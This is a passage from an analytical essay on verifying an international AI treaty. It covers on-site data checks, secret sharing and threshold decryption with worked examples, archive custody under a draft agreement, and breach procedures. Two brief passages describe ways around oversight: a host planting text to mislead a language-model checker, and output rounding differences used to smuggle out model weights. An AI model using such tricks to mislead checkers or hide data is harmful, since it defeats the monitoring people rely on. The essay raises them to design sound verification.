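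The firm designed the test for checking a host's computers. A host would want the same assurance about the inspectorate's machines in the guarded room, and could ask for the test to be run on them too. It might be simpler to leave those machines at the site permanently, much as contaminated OPCW equipment stays behind at a chemical plant, and to destroy the disks while both sides watch. Neither approach shows that nobody copied the data beforehand.

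### Convincing other states

A signed message saying "consistent with the declaration" proves which machine produced it, but not that the machine ran the right check. Governments outside the inspection would have to judge the procedure, which they could do before the inspection began. The inspectorate could publish the checking software so that other states could examine it and try to make it give wrong results. A third party's computer in the guarded room would also help, especially if states took turns supplying it.

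An accusation is harder to support when the inspectorate has kept only results. After the Douma investigation, Russia and Syria asked for the underlying evidence, and an AI inspectorate with only a hash to show would be in a weaker position than the OPCW was. The host would say that its equipment had malfunctioned, and its allies might believe it. The host could clear its name by releasing the disputed record, since anyone with the salt could confirm that the record matched the hash. Refusing would give other states some reason for suspicion, although the host might only be protecting a trade secret.

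Commitments would also help against forgeries like the altered anti-doping files that the GRU published. If someone circulated a document that supposedly came from a host's records, the on-site computers could check it against those records and report only whether it matched.

### Whether less data weakens the inspection

The most serious objection is that a program finds only what it was written to look for. The IAEA's State evaluation groups can look across all the files on a country, but inspectors who receive only a yes or no from each site cannot notice an oddity nobody anticipated. They also have less evidence to draw on if they believe their managers have reached the wrong conclusion.

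Inspectors who take less data away do not necessarily examine less. A company that would never let its training code leave the building might let a sealed computer read all of it. Without on-site processing, the inspectorate might have to settle for power readings and a chip count. Whether on-site processing lets inspectors examine more or less therefore depends on what hosts would otherwise allow, which is a matter for negotiation.

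AI models could make the on-site checks less rigid. Cankaya describes an experimental system in which a language model reads private files and may answer only true, false, unsure or error. Such a model can follow up on unexpected findings, but a host could plant text in its files to mislead it, and the two sides would find the model's reasoning harder to verify than a fixed program. Findings from different sites could also use a few agreed categories instead of yes or no, so that headquarters could compare them. Each extra category would let a corrupted computer hide a little more data in its results.

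### What exists and what it would cost

The fingerprinting paper describes a tap design that its researchers have not yet built. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Their software simulation ran at about 39 megabits a second, roughly 1/2,500 the speed of a typical link at a data centre's edge. Other engineers have built similar devices that reach full speed.

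By the paper's estimate, the host of a data centre with 100,000 chips would have to keep at most 1,260 petabytes a year, on hard drives costing about 22.5 million euros, or less than 1 per cent of the data centre's cost. The estimate is deliberately high because it assumes about 200 bytes of packaging around every word-piece. If each packet had its own hash, the inspectorate would also have to store 200 petabytes of hashes. Hashing 1,000 packets together would cut that to 200 terabytes, but every spot check would then have to open at least 1,000 packets.

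Exact re-running is further from ready. AI chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the order of the calculations, so the same job can give slightly different answers on different machines. Cankaya has reproduced the rounding of a small model, Qwen3 4B, in software, but the software is not yet efficient. For the results to match, the host would have to log its chip type, its software versions and how many requests it processed together, and a software update could still cause a mismatch.

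If inspectors tolerated small differences instead, a host could hide messages in them. The fingerprinting paper estimates that a data centre with 200,000 chips working at full capacity could smuggle out about 40 megabits a second in its answers to users, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case, but a host could use the same method to get the results of undeclared work past the taps.

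Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the guarded room. They prove mathematically that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the private data that went into it. In one system that Cankaya cites, a single chip took 803 seconds to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them passed, the inspectorate could say with 95 per cent confidence that less than 0.028 per cent of that day's work broke the rules. Cankaya extrapolates that each proof would take ten times as much computation for a model 100 times larger. The proofs also work with whole numbers, so they have the same rounding problem.

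Cankaya thinks that governments and companies would accept a system costing less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and preferably less than 1 per cent. The published cost figures for disks and proofs fall within that range, but they exclude the guards, cameras and regular equipment inspections that Cankaya considers necessary at every site.

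## Splitting the keys to stored data

On-site processing leaves a sealed store of raw data at each site, and some records, such as interview notes, still have to go to headquarters. Encryption protects all this data only while the key is safe. A thief who steals the key can read everything encrypted with it, and so can a government that orders the keyholder to hand it over. An inspectorate could keep a single copy in one safe, but a fire or a careless employee might then destroy it and make the data permanently unreadable. Extra copies prevent that but give thieves more chances to steal the key.

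Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) describes a way to avoid this choice. The method divides a key into shares, so that a set number of them restores the key and any smaller number reveals nothing about it. The paper begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. They would need 462 padlocks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. With Shamir's method, each carries one number no longer than the secret itself.

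### A worked example

The method uses arithmetic modulo a prime number, which replaces every result with its remainder after division by that prime. Modulo 17, for example, 22 becomes 5.

Suppose the secret is 7, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. A computer picks a random slope, here 5, and draws the line f(x) = 7 + 5x. The secret is the line's value at x = 0. The holders receive the values at the next three points:

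- f(1) = 12
- f(2) = 17, which becomes 0
- f(3) = 22, which becomes 5

Two points determine a line, so the first and third holders can together recover the secret. Between x = 1 and x = 3 the value goes from 12 to 5, a change of −7, which is the same as 10 modulo 17. Over two steps, that is 5 per step. Going back one step from x = 1 gives 12 − 5 = 7, the secret.

The first holder alone knows only that the line passes through 12 at x = 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 12, and if it were 1, the slope would be 11. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and because the computer chose the slope at random, all 17 remain equally likely to this holder.

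A real key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, and the same argument applies with a larger prime. To require three holders instead of two, the computer uses a curve with an x² term, which takes three points to determine.

### Two of three or all three

An AI inspectorate could give one share of the key to the host, one to itself and one to a third party. The agreement would have to specify whether two shares are enough to unlock the data. In this comparison, each holder has a 10 per cent chance of having its share stolen and a separate 10 per cent chance of refusing to use it, independently of the other holders.

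| Shares needed | Thief obtains the key | Holders cannot open the data |
|---|---|---|
| One key, one holder | 10% | 10% |
| Any one of three (three full copies) | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |

If any two of the three shares unlock the data, the probability that a thief takes enough of them is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. If all three are required, the probability of theft falls to 0.1³ = 0.001, but a single refusal blocks access, and the chance of at least one refusal is 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. Five holders do better than three on both theft and blocked access, but all five must be trustworthy. In every case the thief also needs a copy of the encrypted data.

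Cryptographers themselves have suffered a deadlock. For its 2025 election, the International Association for Cryptologic Research divided the key to the votes among three trustees and required all three to take part. This prevented any two from colluding to read individual votes or decide the outcome, according to the association's announcement, reposted in *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025). One trustee lost his key, so nobody could ever count the votes. The association evidently considered collusion a much greater risk than locking itself out, heise online's *WTF* commented. *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) reported that the association decided to rerun the election and require only two of the three trustees, which means that two could now collude. The association also promised clearer written procedures, according to the journalist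 Graham Turner.

The lost key was an honest mistake by an expert, and an inspectorate's key holders would probably be officials with less training. Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira (2024) observe that election trustees rarely understand their responsibilities clearly. If the holders rehearsed by opening a dummy record every few months, they would discover a missing share while the other two shares were still enough to replace it.

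The 10 per cent figure is more realistic for accidents than for a host with something to hide, which would refuse almost every time. Under an all-three rule, such a host could always block access. Under a two-of-three rule, the inspectorate and the third party could still open the data whenever both were willing, which would be 81 per cent of the time on the same assumptions.

### Opening data without the host

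Hosts would have good reasons to object to that possibility. The store might contain users' conversations or fragments of model weights, and a hostile government could place an agent in the inspectorate and pressure the third party. Iraq's experience with UNSCOM would make the fear hard to dismiss. A company that expected this might fight to keep its most valuable records out of the store.

The IAEA's experience in Iran shows the risk of giving the host a veto. In February 2021 Iran stopped the additional monitoring it had accepted under the 2015 nuclear deal, but agreed to let the agency's equipment keep recording, with the data stored under seal in Iran. Days later the head of Iran's atomic energy organization said that Iran would delete the recordings if the United States did not lift sanctions within three months, according to Press TV's *Iran to delete IAEA cameras' data if US sanctions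 not lifted* (2021). In May the two sides extended the arrangement by one month (IAEA, 2021).

In September 2021 the IAEA and Iran agreed to keep the storage media under both parties' seals, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021). Joint seals resemble a split key, but they only show that someone has opened a container and do not prevent it. Iran's envoy later said that the agency would not get the memory cards until Iran resumed implementing the deal, according to Crisis Group. In June 2022 Iran had the equipment removed. The IAEA's 2022 report of the same title said that the agency might still be able to check Iran's declarations against the stored data if the cameras were reinstalled within three to four weeks. They were not, and IAEA (2025) concluded that the agency could not restore its knowledge of how many centrifuges Iran had made.

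Split keys alone would not have changed this, because Iran physically had the recordings. An inspectorate that wants to open data without the host's help also needs an encrypted copy somewhere the host cannot reach, perhaps with the third party. A thief could not read that copy without the keys, but it would still need to be guarded.

The rule could differ by type of record. For logs of which jobs ran when, requiring any two of the three shares seems reasonable, since the inspectorate needs these logs most when a host stops cooperating. For weights, the rule could require the host's share and either of the other two. The inspectorate would split the key into two halves, both necessary, and give one half to the host and a copy of the other to each remaining holder. On the same 10 per cent assumptions, a thief would succeed in 1.9 per cent of cases and a refusal would block access in 10.9 per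 cent.

### Choosing the third holder

Shamir thought his method ideal for "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests" who have to cooperate. A third holder should therefore be independent of both the host and the inspectorate. It also has to keep a small secret safe for years and respond within days to requests for it.

A private security company would probably be competent and quick, but a court or government in its home country could order it to surrender its share of the key. A neutral state can refuse foreign court orders, though it may give way to pressure from a large trading partner. Another international organization may have legal immunity, but hackers have broken into the UN and the ICRC. If that organization used the same building or network supplier as the inspectorate, one intrusion might expose two shares.

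Under a two-of-three rule, the host's rivals and allies are both poor choices to hold the third key. A rival government would need only one accomplice inside the inspectorate to read everything, while an ally could refuse whenever the host did, restoring the host's veto.

A group of states could reduce these problems by dividing the third share again, so that any three of five must act to use it. If each of the five had the same 10 per cent chances, the overall risks of theft and of deadlock would both fall from 2.8 to about 1.2 per cent. But three governments would have to agree before the third party could act.

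For some records, the customer they concern might be the best holder of a key share. Baker and colleagues suggest that larger organizations could keep their own logs of the data they send to AI models and submit them when asked. By extension, a hospital could hold a share of the key to its patients' records. It would have more reason than an inspectorate to protect them, but it might depend on the host for its software.

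### What a refusal should mean

A host's refusal to use its share does not prove that it has broken the agreement. Suppose one in ten hosts asked to open a record is guilty, and guilty hosts refuse nine times in ten, while innocent hosts refuse one time in ten to protect trade secrets. Out of 100 requests, guilty hosts would refuse 9 and innocent hosts would also refuse 9. If innocent hosts refused only one time in a hundred, about 91 per cent of refusals would come from guilty hosts. Good confidentiality therefore makes refusals easier to interpret, because innocent hosts have less reason to refuse.

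Baker and colleagues mention two legal options for dealing with a host that refuses to cooperate. The agreement could presume that the host has broken the underlying rule, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or it could make the refusal itself a procedural violation. The procedural approach seems fairer as long as innocent hosts still have reasons to refuse. It would also let the inspectorate report the refusal, which nobody can dispute, instead of accusing the host of a breach that the inspectorate cannot prove.

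A host might also claim to have lost its share. Nobody could tell whether it was lying, so the agreement could require it to produce the record from its own files, which inspectors would check against the commitment. A host that produced neither the share nor the record by a deadline would count as refusing. Baker and colleagues list further steps for unresolved cases, including demanding that the host switch off some or all of its AI computers while the investigation continues. They acknowledge that this could be very expensive, so it would make sense only if the suspected violation were dangerous. A third party's refusal should not count against the host.

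Some proposals would apply split control to training as well as to data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes schemes in which a large training run can start only after every required party has cryptographically signed its approval. A veto is much more powerful over training than over inspection data, because withholding approval can block a competitor's work, while withholding a key share from the inspectorate obstructs an investigation.

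### Decrypting without assembling the key

When the holders combine their shares in Shamir's method, the complete key exists on one computer, and an intruder on that computer can copy it. Threshold decryption avoids this by having each holder use its share separately. Das, Ren and Yang (2025) list secure data storage among the proposed uses of threshold decryption.

The shares of 7 can illustrate it. The powers of 8 modulo 103 repeat every 17 steps, so exponents follow the same modulo-17 arithmetic as the shares.

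1. The holders publish 8⁷ = 72 as a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt.
2. To store the number 5, a computer picks a random number, say 2. It calculates 8² = 64 and 72² = 34, and multiplies the 5 by 34 to get 67. It stores 64 and 67 and discards the rest.
3. To decrypt, somebody has to recover the 34. The first holder raises 64 to the power of its share, 12, and gets 72. The third holder raises 64 to the power of its share, 5, and gets 93.
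4. A computer combines these results as 72¹⁰ × 93⁸ = 34. The exponents 10 and 8 depend only on which holders took part. Dividing 67 by 34 gives 5.

The holders have sent out 72 and 93 but have not revealed their shares or the secret 7. In a real system the numbers are so large that nobody has a practical way to work out the shares or the secret from what the holders send. The holders can also generate the shares jointly, so that no single computer ever holds the whole key.

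This calculation is too slow for terabytes of data, so a computer would encrypt each record with a separate ordinary key, and the holders would use threshold decryption only to unlock that small key. They could then open one disputed log without exposing the others.

Holders can also renew their shares without changing the secret. In the example, they add the values of a random line that starts at zero, such as 15x, so the shares 12, 0 and 5 become 10, 13 and 16. The new line still starts at 7. A thief who stole the first share before the change and the third share after it would combine 12 with 16 and get 10 instead of 7. Shamir pointed out that frequent renewal stops thieves from accumulating shares over the years, if the holders destroy the old ones. Shoup (2025) gives a simple way to distribute new shares among up to about 13 holders.

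Each holder could keep its share in a hardware key store, a device that uses a key without releasing it. These devices make casual theft difficult, but they have often failed against experts. One specialist told Baker and colleagues that researchers had broken every such device they had got hold of, and a graduate student with a laptop defeated a certified Intel security chip in 2020. The three holders should buy from different makers so that one flaw does not expose two shares.

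### Data stolen now and read later

A thief can copy encrypted data today and wait for a way to read it. The main worry is a large quantum computer, which could solve certain mathematical problems much faster than ordinary machines can. Nobody has publicly shown one big enough to break modern encryption, and estimates of when one might exist vary widely.

Such a machine would break the kind of threshold decryption in the example. It could work out the secret 7 directly from the published 72, so it would not matter how many holders had shares or how well they guarded them. Ordinary encryption with a long shared key, which would protect the records themselves, is much less vulnerable.

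If a suitable quantum computer appeared in 15 years, weights stolen today would probably be obsolete, but interview notes could still endanger the people in them.

In 2024, the US standards body NIST published encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. An inspectorate could use them from the start, although threshold versions of these methods are newer and less tested. It could also apply Shamir's method directly to an ordinary encryption key. His proof holds regardless of the thief's computing power, so even a thief with a quantum computer would learn nothing from a single share. But the holders would have to assemble the key to use it.

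For the smallest and most dangerous files, the inspectorate could split the data itself instead of encrypting it. Each share is as long as the original, so the invented site's 12 megabytes of interview notes would become 36 megabytes across three holders. A thief with one share would have nothing to decrypt, now or later. Couriers should deliver the shares, because an eavesdropper could record them all on a network with vulnerable encryption and eventually read them.

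Storing less data also helps. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspectorate could choose a random sample of users' data from the hashes alone, so that the host would need to keep only the sample.

### Computing on data that nobody can read

Holders can sometimes compute an answer from split data without reassembling it, using a technique called secure multiparty computation. Suppose one company has 7 chips, split into the shares 12, 0 and 5, and another has 4, split along the line 4 + 2x into the shares 6, 8 and 10. Each holder adds its two shares, which gives 1, 8 and 15 modulo 17. From the 1 and the 15, anyone can work out that the new line starts at 11, the total, but no holder has learned either company's number.

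An inspectorate could use this to work out a country's total AI computing capacity without holding any company's figure. Multiplication is harder because it requires the holders to exchange messages, and a language model performs billions of multiplications for every word-piece it writes. *From Models to Services* (2026) reviews systems that do this. One called PUMA, the first to run a model with 7 billion weights, took about five minutes per word-piece with three parties, so an answer of 400 word-pieces would take about 33 hours. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, the invented site's trillion-weight model would need about 12 hours for each word-piece.

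The amount of communication is also a problem. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites 285 gigabytes for one earlier system. Adding parties slows the computation further, even without network delays. In *Federated Inference* (2026), tests on small models took under a second with two parties and several seconds with five.

Small models designed for the purpose do much better. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) describes a system that predicts how strongly a drug binds to a protein while keeping the data private. It averaged under 10 milliseconds per prediction on two workstations because the researchers designed the model to suit the method. An inspectorate might build a small model that only classifies a record as permitted or suspicious. Its design would probably have to be public, since all sides would want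 to examine it, and a host could then look for ways to fool it.

PUMA's figure also assumes that every party follows the procedure and at most tries to learn more than it should. A host under investigation might send false values. Protections against this exist but add overhead.

Cankaya's draft gives zero-knowledge proofs as the alternative to the guarded room. Only someone who can read the data can produce such a proof, so a host can use one to prove a claim about its own records, but the holders of an encrypted archive cannot use one to find out what is in it.

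Enclaves, the protected areas of a processor used in confidential computing, add far less computing time than the other options. The holders would unlock the data only inside an enclave running software they had all approved, and only the result would come out. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* reports a slowdown of less than 7 per cent in earlier tests. *SecureInfer* (2025) combines an enclave with an ordinary graphics chip outside it and takes about twice as long as the graphics chip alone.

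| Method | Reported speed | Main weakness for an inspectorate |
|---|---|---|
| Multiparty computation, 7 billion weights | About 5 minutes per word-piece | Far too slow for large models |
| Multiparty computation, small drug model | Under 10 milliseconds per prediction | Works only for models built to suit it |
| Zero-knowledge proof, 13 billion weights | 803 seconds per run on one chip | The prover must be able to read the data |
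| Enclave | Less than 7 per cent slower | Depends on the chip maker and on who controls the building |

Enclaves cost little but have a serious weakness. In 2025 several academic teams showed that people with physical access to a server could use inexpensive equipment to defeat the enclaves of major chip makers. Baker and colleagues note that, according to Intel, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's enclave technologies in 2024.

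An enclave in the host's own building should therefore not be the only protection for anything the host is not supposed to read or change. The greater danger is that the host could make a compromised machine falsely report that it is running the approved software. All the key-holders might then approve the same decryption in good faith, and their independence would not protect the data. They should unlock data only on machines that the host cannot reach alone, either in a room that both sides guard or in a third party's building.

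### Opened data and colluding holders

Splitting a key controls when data can be opened, but does not protect the data once it is open. An analyst can photograph a screen, and an intruder on the analyst's computer can copy the file while it is readable. Renewing the key shares afterwards would not retrieve the copy. The shareholders can limit the damage by opening one record at a time and, when a computation can answer the question, by releasing only the result.

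Splitting the key also cannot stop enough holders from colluding. If the inspectorate and the third party both have access to the encrypted copy, they can open it under a two-of-three rule without telling the host, and the decryption leaves no trace. Key stores that log every use would help only if the colluding holders did not control the logs. Requiring the host's share removes this danger, but it restores the host's veto, which a guilty host would use to block decryption.

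## Who holds the data, who sees it, and what follows a breach

Splitting a key controls who can open a record, but an AI agreement would also have to settle where the inspectorate keeps its records and which governments may see them. Published proposals include a central archive at headquarters, a shared archive whose contents the inspectorate passes on to the leading governments, and site custody, in which raw data stays at the host's facility and headquarters keeps little more than findings.

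### The central archive

The IAEA comes close to this arrangement, because many of its cameras and instruments send their data to Vienna. A model treaty on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes something similar for AI. Under Article X, a single international authority would send its own officials on challenge inspections, and they could report to its Executive Council only what was pertinent to the treaty. Under Article XIII, the authority could test models at its own facilities and give governments a summary of the results. No government would gain access to a model it had not trained unless the owner agreed.

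With a central archive, analysts could re-examine old data whenever their methods improved, without asking the host. Companies and governments would also know whom to hold responsible for a leak. But the archive would attract the most capable intelligence services. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached even the third of RAND's five security levels, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders. An archive holding several companies' weights would need the fourth or fifth level, which are meant to withstand attacks by states.

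### The archive shared with Washington and Beijing

Scher and colleagues moved away from a central authority in their 2025 draft agreement, a later version of the same treaty. The United States and China would be the first members of its Executive Council, and each could veto decisions. A technical body would coordinate inspections, and the two countries would also verify compliance through their own intelligence services. Article X requires the technical body to give both countries everything it receives or generates, including declarations, monitoring data and inspection results. The body "does not filter or withhold information" from them.

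The commentary on the draft justifies this arrangement partly by its redundancy, since separate checks by the two countries could catch a mistake by the technical body. Scher and colleagues also believe that the United States and China will insist on verification based on their own analysis. The arrangement leaves the two countries' existing intelligence work alone and limits their autonomy as little as possible. These are serious reasons, because a government that believes a rival's secret project could kill everyone is unlikely to rely on an international agency's word that all is well.

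Other parts of the draft protect information much more strictly. The technical body must take precautions to protect commercial and state secrets. Its staff would examine training data under supervision, with a log of who had seen what, and inspectors could not take data or storage devices out of the training facility. After a challenge inspection, inspectors could pass on only what was pertinent. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft it published describes the technical body as a "neutral information consolidator" following the IAEA's example, and leaves out the duty to hand everything over. The IAEA's example supports only the secrecy, since the agency's model agreement restricts inspection data to its Board and the staff who need it.

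The penalties for leaks are also weaker than they appear. According to the commentary, IAEA staff face criminal penalties for leaks, but the draft sets none for the technical body's staff. The only leak the draft specifically treats as a violation is the unauthorized disclosure of a whistleblower's identity. The listed remedies include extra monitoring, surrender of AI hardware and sanctions, which suit a government better than an employee.

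The duty to share everything would do most harm to the people and governments that supply evidence. Suppose an engineer in Shanghai tells the technical body about a hidden data centre. One paragraph of Article X requires the body to protect the engineer's identity and disclose it only when strictly necessary, but another requires it to give China everything it receives. The draft does not specify which rule prevails. Reporting anonymously would help, but the report's contents might still narrow the source to a few people.

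Allied intelligence services would face the same difficulty. If Britain told the technical body where it suspected a Chinese site, China would learn what Britain knew and perhaps how. Intelligence services commonly share material on condition that the recipient does not pass it on without permission. The commentary suggests borrowing this practice, but the technical body could not promise to follow it. Britain would probably tell only the United States, and the engineer might do the same, since the draft also protects whistleblowers who go directly to a government. The technical body would then know less than its leading members about the two countries best placed to cheat. Commercial espionage is a lesser objection, because it does not weaken the verification the rule is meant to strengthen.

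The technical body may ask for checkpoints of a model during training and for the finished model. Read literally, Article X would send copies to the governments of both leading powers. Article XIII provides that governments will not gain access to models they did not train, but it deals with the technical body's tests, and a lawyer could argue that it covers nothing else. Every other member would also have to report the locations and serial numbers of its large chip clusters and update the list at least every 90 days. Both leading powers would receive all these lists, while the other members would see sensitive information only if the Executive Council invited them to its discussions.

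An amended rule could exclude model weights, whistleblowers' reports and intelligence from other countries. Washington and Beijing could still do their own analysis at the site, because the draft already requires inspectors from both to be present and approve any training run above 10²² operations. They would lose the chance to re-examine raw data at home years later, but they could agree on the software that checks the data.

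### Raw data left at the site

Site custody builds on the sealed store and guarded room already described, and Baker and colleagues add a way to divide control of the computers that analyse the raw data. The inspectorate would supply and operate the machines, while guards trusted by the host would control the room. The guards would search the operators as they left, check that the screens showed only permitted information, and block radio signals, perhaps with a large metal enclosure. Someone could still bribe a guard, but the host already runs that risk in its own data centres.

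Scher and Thiergart encourage companies to build AI data centres apart from other data centres and from sensitive military installations, so that inspectors see less that is unrelated to the agreement. Baker and colleagues also suggest storing users' data in its owner's country and exempting customers who own only small amounts. Hiding a large violation behind that exemption would require a great many small customers to collude.

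Headquarters would still hold the chip register, interview notes and inspection plans.

### What each arrangement would lose

The table applies each arrangement to four cases based on the history of the IAEA and the OPCW. The entries are inferences, since no AI inspectorate exists. They assume the inspectorate has not encrypted the retired server's disk.

| Case | Central archive | Shared archive | Site custody |
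|---|---|---|---|
| A thief steals a retired server | Any raw data left on it, possibly from many hosts | The same, and two governments also have old servers to dispose of | Findings, the chip register, perhaps interview notes |
| An intruder captures staff log-ins near headquarters | Raw data that those employees can open | The same, although the two leading governments would already have it | Findings and inspection plans that those employees can open |
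| An analyst discloses files | Raw data on the hosts the analyst covers | The same, with many more officials able to leak it | Findings, and whatever the analyst remembers from a site |
| A host refuses access | New data only | New data only | All raw data, old and new, unless a copy exists elsewhere |

The shared archive does worst against theft and disclosure. At the 3 per cent annual risk assumed earlier, adding a copy in Washington and another in Beijing raises the chance of a leak over ten years from 26 to 60 per cent. The inspectorate also cannot impose its own security rules on either government.

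The shared archive has a further weakness when one of the two leading powers refuses access. Under the draft, a host must admit challenge inspectors within 24 hours, but the Executive Council has to approve the inspection by consensus. The earlier treaty text required only a majority vote. The draft makes no exception for a member whose own site is under suspicion, so either power could block an inspection of itself. If Beijing turned away the technical body's ordinary inspectors, it could also block a challenge inspection and would still be entitled to everything the body collected in America.

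Site custody exposes the least data to thieves and leakers but depends most on the host's cooperation. This is a serious weakness, because refusals to cooperate have done more lasting damage to verification than most known intrusions. The IAEA continued its inspections after the 2012 theft, but after Iran removed the agency's monitoring equipment in 2022, the IAEA could not reconstruct what it had missed. An agreement based on site custody would therefore need the encrypted outside copy already described, at least for the most important logs. The weights could stay at the site under the host's control, because losing access to them would hurt the inspectorate less than a theft would hurt the company.

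### Compartments inside the inspectorate

Whichever arrangement governments choose, the inspectorate will hold some sensitive files. Compartmentalization limits how many of them one stolen password or one disloyal employee can expose. The OPCW and the IAEA already give staff access only to the information their tasks require. An AI inspectorate could go further, though the additional measures are mostly inferred from failures at other bodies.

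The technical body could give each country its own team, with separate accounts and storage, so that an intruder with one analyst's log-in would reach only one country's files. The draft agreement instead divides the body by task, with divisions for work such as tracking chips, checking how hosts use them and controlling research. The chip trackers need data on every country because chips cross borders. But the draft also has an Information Consolidation division, which would receive declarations and intelligence about every country. An intruder would probably target it first, so it needs internal barriers more than any other division.

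Verification organizations should store findings on a separate system from raw data. Most employees, including those who write reports for governments, need only the findings. With separate systems, a press officer's stolen laptop would give no access to a host's network samples.

Opening raw data should require two people. An analyst would state which record they needed and why, and someone from another team would approve the request on a separate device. If both worked on the same network, an intruder could capture both log-ins and approve their own request. The rule would also make it harder for an employee to copy files onto a memory stick unnoticed, as happened in the Douma case, although two employees could still collude.

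The inspectorate should log every query and send the logs to a machine that its ordinary administrators cannot alter, so that intruders cannot erase them as intruders did at the UN. The logs also need to be kept confidential, because an owner who saw a sudden run of queries about its data centre would realize that inspectors had become suspicious.

Inspectors should travel with clean devices. Before each visit, staff would wipe a laptop and load only the files for that site, with no saved passwords or Wi-Fi networks. Afterwards they would examine it on an isolated bench and wipe it again before reuse. Under the draft's ban on removing data, an inspector would bring home only a finding. The laptop might have to stay behind if anyone had entered raw data on it.

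The inspectorate could apply to its own old equipment a rule that the draft sets for hosts' chips. A broken or surplus chip counts as working until the technical body certifies its destruction, and nobody may salvage or resell its parts without permission. Under the same rule, every inspectorate server, including an old one like the IAEA's, would stay on the inventory, receive security updates and have a named person responsible for it until two witnesses had signed a certificate of destruction with its serial number.

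### Patterns that nobody may see

Keeping inspection data in separate compartments makes some violations harder to notice. Suppose companies in three countries each declare a training run of 4 × 10²³ operations. The draft bans runs above 10²⁴, so each declaration looks legal to the team that reads it. If the three companies were secretly training parts of one model, the total would be 1.2 × 10²⁴, which is over the limit. Somebody would have to compare the files from all three countries to discover this.

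Scher and colleagues mention a similar case, in which a company in one country hires an employee in a second country to operate chips in a third. The team for each country might see only an ordinary employment contract or cloud customer.

With 20 country teams there are 190 possible pairs, so regular meetings between teams would be impractical, and a group that attended every meeting would soon know everything the compartments were supposed to keep apart. Matching software could help. Hosts would submit commitments to their training code and data, and the software would report any commitment that appeared in two countries. This would catch only careless cheats, since companies could alter their files slightly in each country. To catch the others, trusted computers at the sites would have to compare the contents of the files and report only how similar they were.

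A small group could also read the findings from every country and request particular raw data when something looked odd. Its members would become the most valuable targets at the inspectorate, which should therefore rotate them and apply the same two-person rule to their requests. The group would still miss some patterns because it would not know which data to request. The inspectorate could estimate how many by planting invented violations that span several countries and counting how many its staff missed.

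Compartments also make it harder for an inspector to check a doubtful finding with colleagues, a problem that came to light in the Douma dispute. The stricter the compartments, the more useful an outside reviewer with access to all of them would be.

### The first days after a breach

The draft has no general procedure for a breach at the technical body. It does set deadlines for disputes between governments, which must acknowledge a concern within 36 hours and explain themselves within five days. An inspectorate could hold itself to the same deadlines once it discovers an intrusion, though that may be weeks after the break-in, as it was at the Red Cross.

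Anyone named in interview notes should hear of a breach first and directly, since their own government may have stolen the data and they may need time to reach safety. The draft obliges members to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, but that helps only if somebody warns them. The affected hosts would be told next, within 36 hours, and given a list of the records at risk, even if the list was uncertain, so that they could change passwords, move equipment or bring forward a product launch. The other members could wait for a general notice until staff had shut the intruder out, because the intruder might work for one of them. But under the draft's duty to share everything, the technical body could not keep its investigation from Washington or Beijing, even if it suspected one of them.

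Staff should rebuild the affected machines before replacing keys, because an intruder who still has access can copy new keys as staff create them. They can then issue new keys and re-encrypt the remaining files. If the intruder took the private keys that cameras and power meters use to sign their records, inspectors would have to visit the sites to replace those keys. Until then, they should not treat new records signed with the old keys as proof.

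The inspectorate should stop sending raw data to headquarters while it investigates, but its instruments should keep recording at the site under seal. Switching them off would leave a permanent gap in the record and could force the host to turn off its chips, which the draft requires when the technical body cannot obtain sufficient assurance about how they are being used. If an H100 rents for two dollars an hour, as Baker and colleagues assume in a cost estimate, the invented site's 100,000 chips would lose about 4.8 million dollars of computing time a day because of a security failure that was not the host's. A rival could try to cause such a shutdown by attacking the inspectorate, so the agreement should allow a short grace period during which inspectors on site watch the chips in person.

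Hosts have little prospect of compensation for a breach under the OPCW's and the IAEA's rules. Losses involving software are particularly hard to prove, because a company may never learn whether a rival used its stolen training method. An AI agreement could instead set fixed payments for each kind of record, due whenever the inspectorate could not show that the record was safe. This would be quicker than litigation and would give the inspectorate a financial reason to hold less data. The payments would need a cap, because one company's stolen model might be worth more than the inspectorate's annual budget. Under the draft, members of the Executive Council fund that budget, so American and Chinese taxpayers would at first bear most of the cost.

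### Whether a host may suspend inspections

A leak gives a host good reason to stop supplying data, but a cheating host would welcome a leak as an excuse and might even arrange one. The draft gives governments no right to suspend inspections, so a government that wanted to end them would have to withdraw from the agreement, giving 12 months' notice and removing or disabling its large chip clusters during that period.

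That seems too rigid. A better rule might let a host suspend only the transfer of raw data out of its facility, for perhaps 30 days, while cameras kept recording and inspectors stayed on site, where they could read their instruments. If the host wanted longer, an independent technical panel would have to agree that the weakness still existed. This rule suits site custody, because very little raw data leaves the building under that arrangement anyway and a suspension would hinder the inspectorate little.

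Baker and colleagues propose that the inspectorate ask for clarification in doubtful cases before taking the more intrusive steps already described. They cite arms control studies that favour permanent commissions of experts for this purpose. They also suggest partial penalties, so that a host could not hide a large violation behind many small, ambiguous ones. A host that suspended transfers after every minor security scare might deserve a partial penalty.

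Belfield proposes a different kind of pressure, allowing only countries that comply with an international AI agency's safeguards to import the most advanced chips. This would matter little to a country that makes its own chips or already has enough.

### The country that hosts the headquarters

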